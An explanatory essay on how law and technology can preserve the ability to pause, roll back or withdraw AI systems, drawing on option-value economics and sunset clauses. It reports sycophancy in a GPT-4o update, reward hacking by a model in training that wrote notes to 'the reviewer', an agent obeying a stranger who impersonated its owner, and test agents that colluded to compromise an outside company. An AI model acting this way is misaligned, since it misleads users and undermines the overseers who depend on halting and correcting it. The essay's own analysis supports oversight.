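# How law can keep open the choice to pause, retrain or roll back AI systems

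## What does it take to stop an AI system or return it to an earlier version?

Reversibility, in the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), means that a government can change its mind about an AI system after a company has built it and the public has begun to use it. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which statutes identify by computing power, cost, revenue or a regulator's list. Officials might want a developer to switch off such a model for a while, train it further to change its behaviour, or return users to an earlier version. These options are available only if the legal power to order them, the technical means to carry them out and the records needed to judge them already exist. Winter and Bullock (2026) estimate in the essay *Radical Optionality* that recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible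 legal powers takes years. They think a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will probably start too late.

### How developers build and serve a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run or modify the model. Developers set the weights through training, in which software runs the model on examples, measures how far its output falls short of a target, and repeatedly makes slight adjustments to the weights. Training on a vast body of text produces a base model, and post-training then shapes how it behaves. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, describes its post-training in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its engineers first tune the base model on ideal answers written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which they score the model's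 answers and adjust the weights to favour the kind that score well. Along the way, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and can resume training from one if a later stretch goes wrong.

For most frontier models, inference (running a finished model to produce output) happens on servers operated by the developer or a cloud company. Users send requests over the internet and never hold the model's weights. This arrangement, called hosted access, makes most halts possible because the operator can stop answering requests. Developers of open-weight models instead publish the weights for anyone to download. Even hosted access can involve several firms. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, explains in *Model deprecations*, its public schedule of which models it still offers, that Amazon's Bedrock service and one of Google's cloud services set their own dates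 for retiring Claude models.

### Pausing, rolling back, retraining, withdrawing, recalling, deleting

A pause is a temporary halt to training, release or operation. A rollback returns a service or a training run to an earlier saved version. Retraining is further or repeated training to change what a model does, and it produces a new version that may or may not be better. Withdrawal stops further supply of a model, while recall takes what customers already have out of service. Deletion destroys copies of a model's weights, and nobody can roll back to a version once its last copy is gone.

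Using these words loosely leaves gaps. A pause in training does not stop the version already in use, and a withdrawal may leave existing customers' systems running. The European Union's AI Act defines recall broadly enough to include disabling a system in use. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how AI systems can be halted, that definition alone extends the Act's market powers to a system in operation.

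In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that had made the model sycophantic. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Before launch, automated evaluations had looked good and the small group of users who tried the update had liked it, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it released the update despite the testers' concerns.

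OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had recognised the fault, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives ahead of a user's message. This quickly reduced the problem without changing the model's weights. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable during the switch. Although OpenAI held the old weights, ran the service and wanted to go back, it needed two days to recognise the fault and about two more to finish correcting it.

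In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back its model Mythos Preview during training, before release. The company disclosed this on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). During reinforcement learning, the model had begun reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task. It was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint that predated the behaviour. It also changed the training environments (the tasks and scoring from which the model learns) so that the model would not pick up the same habits again. Without those changes, the behaviour might have returned within a few days.

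Both rollbacks worked because a good earlier version existed and someone noticed the problem in time. Both were voluntary, and the details come from the companies.

### What a later decision-maker needs

Halting authority is a legal power to order that an AI system or its development stop, or continue only within limits. Without it, officials can request these measures but not require them. A power made for another purpose may also cause a wider stop than its terms require. In June 2026, a US export-control directive barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both from everyone. Whoever receives an order must also be able to check where it comes from, because a system that obeys anyone who asks it to stop is easy to sabotage. Perez cites a documented case in which an agent (a model that acts through software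 tools) shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges at the request of a stranger who had merely changed a display name to match the owner's.

Capacity to halt is the technical and organisational ability to stop an AI system, and having the authority to stop it does not guarantee that ability. Perez had language models from two rival laboratories code some 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harms. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nothing stopped the system. He then looked at the cases where a stop had been possible but did not happen. In cases involving deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, somebody usually had a practical means of intervening but no clear authority to use it. In cases involving vehicles, robots and agents, the means were mostly missing. The percentages are less reliable than the general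 pattern, because coding by language model is imprecise and judgements about what could have stopped a past incident are speculative. If the pattern holds, a statute that only grants powers will help least with agents, because the ability to stop them has to exist before anyone can order its use.

A decision to halt a system also depends on what signals justify it and whose knowledge counts. In the GPT-4o episode, the testers who sensed a problem were right, but OpenAI gave more weight to its measurements and to the users who liked the update. It has since promised to let such qualitative judgements block a launch. An outside authority is in a weaker position than those testers were. As Perez notes, Anthropic did not disclose its February rollback at the time, so a regulator that relied on public statements would have learnt about the reward hacking six months late.

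Restart conditions specify what a developer must show, and to whom, before a halted system may run again. In Perez's assessment, current legal provisions for stopping AI almost entirely neglect them. Companies have had to improvise their own. In April 2026 Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for roughly a month, after faulty environments began arriving faster than its staff could vet them. It flagged more than 10% of those in use, for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and required every repaired environment to pass a new certification before it entered another training run. The certification served as a restart condition, but Anthropic wrote the test, applied it and judged the result itself. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.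 A public rule on restarting would have to specify who certifies as well as what they certify.

### Where a running agent can be halted

Agents are harder to stop than chatbots because their activity is spread across several machines and companies. The model only produces text. When it produces a request to send an email, a separate program that holds the password to the email account sends the email. The program and the model usually run on servers that belong to different companies. Perez identifies six places where someone can intervene.

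| Site | What a halt there does | Who typically controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Stops new output | Model provider |
| Interfaces to tools and services | Cuts the agent off from a tool | Deployer (the firm using the agent) |
| The program's server | Shuts down the program that carries out the model's requests | Deployer or cloud operator |
| The model's servers | Stops the model answering requests | Model provider |
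| The computing hardware | Withholds access to the processors | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | Cuts electricity to the equipment | Utility or data centre |

A retailer might use an AI agent to restock a warehouse and give it access to a company payment account. If the model provider stops the model from generating output, the program that carries out the model's instructions can still place an order it received a second earlier. If the retailer cuts the agent's connection to one supplier, the program may retry or reach another supplier through a different tool. Shutting down the program's server ends this deployment for the moment, but others can still use the model, and someone can restart the program on another machine. Shutting down the model's servers leaves the retailer's program running and does not recall requests it has already sent to other services.

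Chips and power, the two lowest layers, offer less decisive control than they appear to. Export controls, the existing legal control over chips, govern who may acquire processors but not how owners operate them afterwards. Cutting the power stops only the equipment on that supply. It can also corrupt the logs that investigators would need to reconstruct what happened, so an authority that wants an explanation should secure the logs first.

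Perez does not claim that the six sites are exhaustive, and an incident in July 2026 revealed another. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, which should have run in isolation during an internal security test, communicated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not alter. About 700 of them then compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Breaking up such a collective would have required closing the channel between the agents, and none of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed addresses that channel.

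Ordinary measures are often the most effective way to stop an AI agent. The program that runs it is conventional software, so revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection will stop it whatever the model produces. A capable system may still try to resist or evade a halt, so Perez wants stops to depend on controls that the agent cannot alter.

The larger difficulty is coordination. In the warehouse example, the model provider cannot control the retailer's payment account, and the retailer cannot switch off the model. Perez compares this to the containment of Conficker, a computer worm that spread from November 2008. That effort involved antivirus vendors, internet service providers and the bodies that register domain names. Everyone had to agree to each step, because the group, as one participant recalled, "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". A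 public authority facing an agent spread across five companies would be in much the same position unless the law had already given it power over each of them.

### What no halt undoes

Stopping an agent completely does not undo its past actions, such as sending messages, making payments or changing database records. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that receive new instructions in mid-task, divides an agent's state into two parts. The epistemic state is the information the agent has accumulated, which an operator can always roll back by cutting the record short. The world state is everything the agent has changed outside itself, and how far anyone can restore it depends on what the agent did.

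The paper therefore sorts actions by their effects. Looking up a price changes nothing, so there is nothing to restore. An action is reversible if an inverse action restores the world to its earlier state. For example, an agent that creates a folder can delete it. An action is irreversible if nothing can compensate for it, or if compensation would be prohibitively expensive. The boundary therefore depends partly on cost, and often on time. A retailer may be able to cancel a mistaken order within the hour but be stuck with the goods the next day, so a delay in stopping the system can make reversible actions irreversible.

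The classification depends on the tools an agent has, and the paper expresses it as a ratio between 0 and 1, which the operator can know before the task begins. A deployer could therefore decide in advance how much power to give the agent to take actions that can't be undone. Chatbots pose a milder version of the problem. OpenAI's rollback gave users a better-behaved model, but it could not undo anything they had done because of the earlier version's flattery.

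Developers also lose control of a model's weights once they publish them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, says that released models cannot be recalled and that users can get round their built-in safeguards by further training or clever prompting. Copies multiply fast, and CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* counts thousands of variants on Hugging Face from which somebody has deliberately stripped every safeguard. A developer can withdraw a model by taking down its own download page, but it cannot recall the copies on other people's machines. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the spread of risk after release as international and irreversible. The measures it recommends mostly apply before release. They include tests in which evaluators deliberately retrain a model for harm, and filtering dangerous material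 out of the training data, which is currently the hardest safeguard to remove afterwards. Governments can therefore choose freely what happens to an open-weight model only before it is published.

Theft of a model's weights has the same result, though the developer did not choose it. A thief can run the model on hardware beyond the reach of any court order, and the developer's off-switch does not affect the stolen copy. Anthropic judged that Mythos was capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers. From April 2026 it cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and it set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. Companies usually classify such measures as security, but the measures also preserve the option to halt a model, since an order to stop binds only those who hold the weights lawfully or whom the authorities can find.

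Older versions can also disappear, which makes it impossible to go back to them. Commercial models are soon retired. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose identifier carries the date 29 September 2025, on 30 November 2026. Requests to a retired model fail. The company promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. But a retired model can still be preserved. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of all models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It did so to make sure that "we aren't irreversibly closing any doors". The commentator thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything seen at other AI labs.

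Anthropic cited users who value particular models, research on past models, safety and, most speculatively, the welfare of the models themselves. These reasons had little to do with regulators, but the pledge would still give limited help to a government that wanted an earlier version back. Storing weights costs little, but the cost of serving models to the public rises roughly in line with their number. Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3 open to paying users after its retirement on 5 January 2026, and to others on request, but in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* it declined to promise the same for every model. A regulator who asked for a retired model would usually have to wait while engineers put it back on servers and tested it.

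The commitment is also limited to released models and those in significant internal use, so it does not cover an intermediate checkpoint like the one used to rescue the Mythos Preview run. It is voluntary, so the company can revise it, and it lasts only as long as the company does. Every stored copy could also be stolen, which gives a developer a defensible reason to delete a model that has proved dangerous, even though that may be the model investigators most need to examine. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would make preserving the weights a legal duty when officials order a stop.

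## When is keeping an option open worth what it costs?

Storing old weights, staffing a regulator and rehearsing a rollback all cost money that has to be spent before anyone knows whether a halt will be necessary. Whether the expense makes sense depends on option value, the extra worth of a choice that people can still change once they know more. Economists first worked out how to calculate option value for forests, roads and factories.

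### Forests, roads and factories

Arrow and Fisher (1974) set out the basic model in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. The owner of a tract of wild land can develop it now, or leave it alone and decide again later. Development is permanent. The owner doesn't yet know how much the land is worth in its natural state, but will find out before the second decision. Conventional cost-benefit analysis replaces the unknown value with its average and compares the totals. That undervalues preservation, because only an owner who has left the land wild can still choose, once its value is known, whether to preserve or develop it.

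The mathematics rests on one inequality. If X and Y are the uncertain values of preserving and developing in the second period, and E stands for the average over all possible outcomes, then

E[max(X, Y)] ≥ max(E[X], E[Y]).

On the left, the owner learns the values and then picks the better option. On the right, the owner picks whichever option looks better on average, without learning more. The difference between the two is the quasi-option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains that he and Arrow added "quasi" to distinguish it from an older concept that depended on people's dislike of risk. Quasi-option value does not depend on that dislike, so even an owner who cares only about averages should take it into account.

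The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year while studying a motorway around Paris that threatened public forests. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), he proved that planners who replace uncertain values with averages make irreversible decisions too often.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to companies in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. They compared an investment opportunity to a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy a share at a fixed price. Economists call such opportunities real options. In the book's best-known example, a factory costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for 200 today, and from next year it will sell for either 100 or 300 forever, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now yields an average profit of 600,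 so by the usual rule the company should build. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises yields 773, according to the recalculation in *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015). A company that builds now therefore gives up an option to wait that is worth 173. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) found in simulations that, under reasonable assumptions, a company should wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

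Fisher stresses that delay is valuable only because the decision-maker learns something in the meantime. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the corresponding rule that investors should invest only when the cost of deferring exceeds the value of the information gained by waiting.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein brought the idea into the law of risk. His *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposed that regulators who do not know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is should buy an "option" to prevent it later. His *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) describes this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in. He finds an implicit version of the idea in the US National Environmental Policy Act. A government can also stay flexible by letting a system run while keeping the ability to withdraw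 it, and the value of doing so can be very different from the value of freezing the status quo.

### Waiting compared with acting reversibly

Suppose an AI system can run for two periods. With probability 0.8 it is good and benefits society by 10 arbitrary units in each period. With probability 0.2 it is bad and harms society by 30 in each. Everyone learns which kind it is after the first period. Running the system for one period without knowing this gives an average result of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If the government knows which kind it is and runs the system only if it is good, the average is 0.8 × 10 = 8.

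| Choice | Period one | Period two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy irreversibly | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Deploy with a perfect, free rollback | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Wait, and the truth emerges anyway | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Wait, when only deployment reveals the truth | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Informed waiting and reversible deployment both yield 8 in period two, because by then the government knows whether the system is bad and can avoid using it if so. Reversible deployment also yields an average gain of 2 in period one, with a one-in-five risk of losing 30 in that period. With a perfect rollback, uncertainty about the future no longer affects when to start. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* makes this point about capital in general, arguing that the owner of a fully reversible investment need only compare current revenue with current cost. If the average gain in period one were negative, waiting would be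 better than deploying, even with a perfect rollback.

The bottom row shows that whether waiting is worthwhile depends on where the information comes from. Arrow and Fisher assumed that it would arrive with time whatever the owner did. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann 1985) calls this "independent learning". Without independent learning, a government that waits faces the same gamble one period later with half as much to gain, so it would have done better to deploy irreversibly.

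AI systems probably involve both kinds of learning. Laboratory tests, audits and experience with similar models can reveal some faults before release, but others become clear only in use, as with the sycophantic GPT-4o update. A small trial can provide much of the information that a full release would, at lower risk. Suppose releasing the example system to a tenth of its users brings a tenth of the gains and losses but shows for certain whether the system is good or bad. Even if nobody could withdraw it from those users, the trial would be worth 7.6. That is 0.2 in period one plus 8 from full deployment of a good system in period two, minus 0.6 for a bad system that stays in use among the trial users.

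Economists have disagreed about how to measure the advantage of waiting as a single number. Fisher claimed that the Arrow-Fisher and Dixit-Pindyck measures were equivalent. Mensink and Requate found errors in his proof and replied with *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, then worked out exactly how they differ. Quasi-option value, the Arrow-Fisher measure, is what learning adds for someone who has already decided to wait, here 8 − 2 = 6. The Dixit-Pindyck value is what the option to postpone adds to the best now-or-never choice, here 8 − 4 = 4. An advocate of delay who quoted 6 would overstate the case, because waiting also gives up the 2 that period one would have brought.

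Quasi-option value can be positive even when delay is a mistake. Fisher and Hanemann note in the published version of *Quasi-option value* (1987) that preservation may not have a positive net benefit even though this kind of learning always has positive value. If the system had a 0.9 chance of being good, the quasi-option value would be 3, but irreversible deployment would be worth 12 and waiting only 9.

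### A rollback that can fail

Real rollbacks are neither perfect nor free. Let q be the probability that a rollback works when the system is bad, f the probability that someone wrongly stops a good system, and c the cost of maintaining the power to stop it. Period one still yields 2. In period two, a good system yields its 10 only if nobody stops it by mistake, and a bad one still loses 30 if the rollback fails. Deployment is therefore worth

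2 + 0.8 × (1 − f) × 10 − 0.2 × (1 − q) × 30 − c = 4 + 6q − 8f − c.

If f and c are zero, this becomes 4 + 6q. Waiting for information that arrives anyway is worth 8, so waiting is better when q is below two thirds. Bernanke's rule gives the same answer. Deferring gives up the 2 that period one would have brought and avoids the losses that a failed rollback would allow, which average 6 × (1 − q). These are equal when q is two thirds. The threshold depends on these numbers, but the comparison applies generally. If only deployment reveals the truth, waiting is worth 2, and deployment is better even with a rollback that never works.

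Mistaken halts and running costs can reverse the result. If a rollback works nine times in ten, costs nothing and is never misused, deployment is worth 9.4. A one-in-ten chance of wrongly stopping a good system and a running cost of 1 together reduce that to 7.6, which is below the value of waiting.

Compared with irreversible deployment, the power to stop is worth having only when 6q − 8f is greater than c. In this example, an extra percentage point of mistaken halts does more harm than an extra point of successful halts does good, because good systems are four times as common as bad ones, while a bad system's losses are only three times a good one's gains. An authority that halted good and bad systems at the same rate would therefore be worse than no authority. Better evidence can raise q and lower f together, which is a reason to fund evidence-gathering as well as legal powers. Restart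 conditions also matter, because letting a wrongly stopped system resume halfway through the period halves the loss from mistaken halts, from 8f to 4f.

### Losses from acting and losses from waiting

Arrow and Fisher's landowner faces one irreversible choice, development, but many public decisions involve two. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives climate policy as an example. A government cannot recover money spent on cutting emissions, and it cannot reverse the warming that occurs while it waits. AI policy has the same structure, since people whom a good system would have helped in period one do not get that help later. In the worked example, waiting gives up an average benefit of 8 in period one to avoid an average loss of 6.

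Delay may also reduce the benefit still available. If a year's wait cut a good system's later benefit from 10 to 5, perhaps because the disease it was meant to treat had spread, informed waiting would be worth 4, the same as irreversible deployment. Harm can also outlast a rollback, as with an agent's mistaken payments. If a bad system leaves 10 of harm in period two even after a successful rollback, this lowers the average value of deployment with rollback by 2, and its advantage over waiting disappears.

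A warning that an effect is "irreversible" does not settle which way to err. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. He separates the economists' concern with flexibility from an ethical concern that some losses are different in kind, so more money or more of something else does not make up for them. The worked example captures only the economists' concern, because it puts every gain and loss on one scale. The OECD adds that irreversibility comes in degrees, since a cleared forest may grow back and look much the same but have different ecological features.

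Even in the economists' sense, irreversibility does not always call for more caution. The result that it does is most secure for an all-or-nothing choice like the landowner's. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that this result holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. Laws, like technologies, can be hard to reverse, and Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, uses option theory to argue against passing AI bills.

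### When nobody knows the odds

The figure of 0.8 is invented, and no one has a reliable equivalent for a frontier model. Changing it changes which choice is best.

| Chance that the system is good | Deploy irreversibly | Deploy with a perfect, free rollback | Wait, and the truth emerges anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −4 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 15 | 9 |

Two officials who put the odds at 0.7 and 0.9 would disagree about whether to deploy at all, but they would agree that deploying with a perfect rollback is better than deploying without one, since that holds in every row. The rollback adds 9 at odds of 0.7 and 3 at odds of 0.9, so the official who trusts the system less should be willing to spend three times as much on it.

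The OECD argues that the framework still applies when the probabilities are unknown, provided that waiting may reveal something about them. Otherwise, delay has no benefit. Averages are also a poor guide when the worst outcome is extreme, so Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* sets out a separate principle for catastrophic risks, under which regulators take special precautions against the worst case. In the worked example, a rollback limits losses in period two but not in period one. If a bad system could do catastrophic damage before anyone recognised the problem, only precautions taken before deployment would help.

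Evidence on the size of option values outside finance is thin. The OECD reports a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, which found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than getting the ordinary valuation of the forests right. By contrast, Corrigan and colleagues found a large option value in a 2008 survey of only 158 people about water quality in Clear Lake, Iowa. The compensation respondents implicitly wanted for committing at once, without another year to learn, was more than 75% of the total they would pay. Neither result transfers to AI, though the Costa Rican study is a reminder that an elaborate estimate of option value is little use if the basic estimates of benefit and harm are badly wrong.

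### Late evidence and unused powers

The example assumes that the truth is known after period one. Suppose instead that it is known by then only with probability s, and otherwise becomes known after period two, too late to be useful. A government that waited and learned nothing would then have to gamble in period two. Waiting is now worth 2 + 6s, and deployment with a perfect rollback is worth 4 + 6s, so a lower s reduces both by the same amount. Waiting beats irreversible deployment only if s is greater than one third. A pause therefore makes sense as a way of learning only if there is a fair chance that the research will finish before the pause ends.

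The value of s can also differ between a company and its regulator. OpenAI recognised the GPT-4o problem within two days. Anyone who relied on Anthropic's public statements learnt of the Mythos Preview rollback six months after it happened. In that case, a rollback power held by the regulator would have been worth much less than one held by the company, unless the law had also required prompt reporting.

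Option theory also assumes that whoever holds an option will use it when that is the better choice. The "max" in the formulas builds in this assumption by always selecting the better course. Officials and companies are less dependable. A rollback succeeds only if several steps go right, and q is the product of their probabilities. If someone notices the fault in time nine times out of ten, the responsible official then orders a halt eight times out of ten, and the engineers then carry it out successfully nine times out of ten, q is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.65. That is just below the two-thirds threshold, even though each step is likely to succeed.

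An official may have good reason to hesitate, because stopping a system that people rely on also causes harm. Let k be the harm from the disruption when the government stops a bad system. With a rollback that otherwise works perfectly, deployment is worth 10 − 0.2k. When k is 10, this is 8, no better than informed waiting. When k is 30, stopping the system does as much harm as leaving it running, so the rollback adds nothing to irreversible deployment. k will rise each year as hospitals, banks and government departments build their work around a model, unless they keep a substitute they can switch to. The option to roll back can therefore lose its value even while the statute is in force and the old weights are in storage.

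## How do sunset clauses let later legislators reconsider, and when do they fail?

A sunset clause ends a law, power or order on a set date unless someone renews it. Legislators add one so that their successors, who will know more, have to decide again. Whether the clause keeps options open depends on what expires, because a government can lose its power to stop an AI system when the date passes.

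### What can expire, and what a lapse does

Some sunsets end a whole statute. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, which makes companies disclose certain uses of generative AI, was due to be repealed in May 2025, but the state legislature later moved the date to July 2027. Other sunsets end only one power within a statute, or an individual order. England's first lockdown regulations, made in March 2020, were set to expire after six months, and the health secretary had to review them every 21 days. The 1984 public health Act that authorised them had no end date.

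A general sunset law covers many public bodies at once. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) describes the system in Texas, where each agency first assesses itself. A state commission's staff then examine the agency's performance, its costs and whether it is needed, and the commission holds public hearings.

Mandatory reviews and sunrise clauses are related devices that don't make a law expire. A mandatory review requires officials to study a law and report on it, but the law continues whatever they find. A sunrise clause delays a law until certain conditions are met. Frazier's *Avoiding Policy Malpractice in the Age of AI* distinguishes this from a later start date, because a true sunrise clause sets out a checklist of conditions, such as the agency having staff and money. His *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* gives the example of California's privacy agency,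 which fell behind in writing its rules, so a court postponed their enforcement. Delay can also help a bill pass. Fagan's *Political Paralysis and Timing Rules* builds on an argument by Daniel Herz-Roiphe and David Singh Grewal that lawmakers may accept a difficult reform that takes effect later, even if they would reject it today. But if a halting power can't take effect until it is funded, a legislature can block it indefinitely by never providing the money.

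The effect of a lapse differs from one kind of provision to another.

| What expires | What happens if nobody renews it |
|---|---|
| A restriction on developers | Developers may proceed |
| A power to order a halt | Officials can no longer order a stop |
| An individual halt order | The system may resume, and officials can issue a new order |
| A waiver from existing rules | The rules apply again |
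| A ban on regulating | Regulators may act |

A sunset clause reopens the choice to proceed when it ends a restriction, but if it ends a power to halt AI systems, it removes the choice to stop them. Legislators can pass either law again, but they may be too late. If a ban on publishing a dangerous model's weights lapsed for a month, a developer could publish them in that month, and renewing the ban would not bring the copies back.

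The last row of the table has a precedent in space law. ICLE, an American law-and-economics research centre, recommends sunsets and periodic review for future AI rules. It praises a 2004 statute that barred safety regulations for commercial human spaceflight until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred. Congress has since moved that date to 2028. A regulator would have more options once such a ban expired, but those who benefit from the ban can campaign to renew it.

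Elbridge Gerry, a member of the first US Congress, explained this asymmetry by arguing that without a sunset clause, the president or a single house could block a law's repeal. With one, either can block its renewal, although Congress can override a veto with two-thirds majorities in both houses. If a power to halt AI systems has a sunset clause, it therefore needs the agreement of both houses and the president each time it is due to expire, and opponents need the support of only one of the three to let it lapse.

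Even a small risk of failure at each renewal adds up. Suppose a power expires every two years and each renewal independently has a 90% chance of success. The chance that the power survives five renewals is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. In the earlier example, a rollback that depended on noticing the fault, ordering the halt and carrying it out had about a 0.65 chance of success. If the power must also have survived five renewals, that chance falls to about 0.38.

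### The case for temporary laws

Temporary laws are older and more common than their reputation suggests. Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) traces them to the colonial legislatures, most of which had committees to report on laws due for renewal. The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended this limit because it forces Congress to debate the need for an army and vote on it publicly.

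Gersen says the only formal difference between temporary and permanent laws is what happens when the legislature does nothing. He argues that this difference lets laws rest on better information, because legislators who decide in stages can use what they learn between votes. Venture capitalists do the same when they release money in instalments and keep the right to abandon a project. The benefit is greatest when the first decision has a high chance of being wrong. If the first version was right, a sunset clause makes the legislature repeat its work and gives opponents a chance to end a good law without having to repeal it.

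Gersen's second argument is that a temporary law lets politicians respond to public fear without committing the country for decades. People often overestimate the risk of something that has just happened, and politicians may be unable to resist the demand for action. By the next vote, the alarm may have faded. His third argument is that temporary laws give lobbyists more reason to be honest. Lobbyists often know more than legislators and have reasons to hide what hurts them, but if they must return in two years, legislators can punish a deception at the next vote.

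In Gersen's analysis, sunset clauses mainly move legislative work from the present legislature to a later one, and do not clearly increase the total. A temporary law has to be passed again to stay in force, but it is usually easier to pass at first than a permanent one, and few opponents will bother to seek the repeal of a law that is about to expire.

In *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), Sofia Ranchordás defends sunset clauses alongside experimental laws, which apply for a limited time to a limited group or area so that officials can compare results. In *The Constitutional Value of Sunset Clauses* (2017), Antonios Kouroutakis treats sunset clauses as a way for parliaments to keep control over powers they give to the executive.

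### Kysar's objections

Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, doubts that legislators use the vote on renewing an expiring law to learn. She notes that Congress can already amend a permanent law when the evidence changes. Her example is a ban on entry by foreigners with HIV, which Congress wrote into statute in 1993 and removed in 2008 because scientists no longer saw a health risk. The example is weaker than she suggests, because the correction took fifteen years.

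Kysar's stronger objection is that legislators can sell the same temporary law repeatedly. Gersen's own formula implies that interest groups should pay less for a temporary law. If a law brings a group a benefit v in the first period, and the group values each later period at δ times the one before, a permanent law is worth v/(1 − δ). With δ at 0.9, this is 10v, while a law that lasts two periods is worth 1.9v. But campaign finance rules cap what a donor may give at one time, so a series of renewals can bring in more than a single permanent deal. Kysar quotes a member of Congress who, when asked why certain tax breaks were not permanent, answered, "I'd lose all my friends!"

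By the time President Obama proposed making the federal research tax credit permanent in his 2011 budget, Congress had been continually renewing it for almost three decades. Senate Republicans responded by asking for another extension, with improvements. Viswanathan (2007), in *Sunset Provisions in the Tax Code*, argues that Congress used sunsets to get around budget limits and pass laws that were in reality permanent.

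Defenders of sunsets reply that legislators can also extract contributions by threatening to repeal a permanent law. Kysar answers that this threat is weaker, because repeal requires action and expiry does not. If she is right and a power to halt AI systems had a sunset, AI companies would have a regular chance to lobby against it, and legislators would have a reason to renew it temporarily rather than make it permanent.

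Kysar also disputes the argument from fear, because people underestimate new risks as well as overestimate them. They dislike giving up what they already have, weigh an immediate loss more heavily than a later one, and interpret evidence to fit their existing views. Lawmakers took decades to regulate lead, asbestos and cigarettes. Gersen had accepted that public demand for regulation may be too low before a disaster. A power over AI systems passed after an alarming incident might come up for renewal during a quiet period. Legislators might then correct an overreaction, or they might return to the complacency that preceded the incident.

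Evidence from a temporary rule may also mislead legislators. Companies may put off expensive changes if they expect the rule to expire, so legislators learn little about how a permanent one would work. If officials never use a power to halt AI systems during its first two years, legislators may find it hard to tell whether the power was unnecessary or made developers more careful.

Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, find Kysar's argument against sunset clauses compelling for taxes but think she applies it too broadly. Kysar relaxes her presumption against sunsets in emergencies and experiments, where she thinks the problems are less likely to arise. The two sides are therefore closer on AI than on tax, though they still disagree about whether anyone can choose a sensible expiry date in advance.

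*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models renewal as depending on whether key legislators find the underlying permanent policy acceptable, rather than on the merits of the temporary policy. If a temporary power to halt AI systems lapsed, regulators would still have any workable permanent power that the law gave them. If there were no permanent power, the temporary one would be most vulnerable to legislators who are content with regulators having no halting power.

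*After the sunset* (2013) argues that a temporary law can affect conduct after it has lapsed. Companies might keep a safety procedure they had already paid for, but officials could no longer order anyone to stop running an AI system.

### What happened in the American states

Colorado passed the first modern state sunset law in 1976, and most other states followed within a few years. Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, counted 505 reviews in eleven states, mostly from the preceding decade. The states ended 104 (21%) of the boards or laws under review. Ohio accounts for most of these terminations because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees. Without Ohio, the share falls to about 11%.

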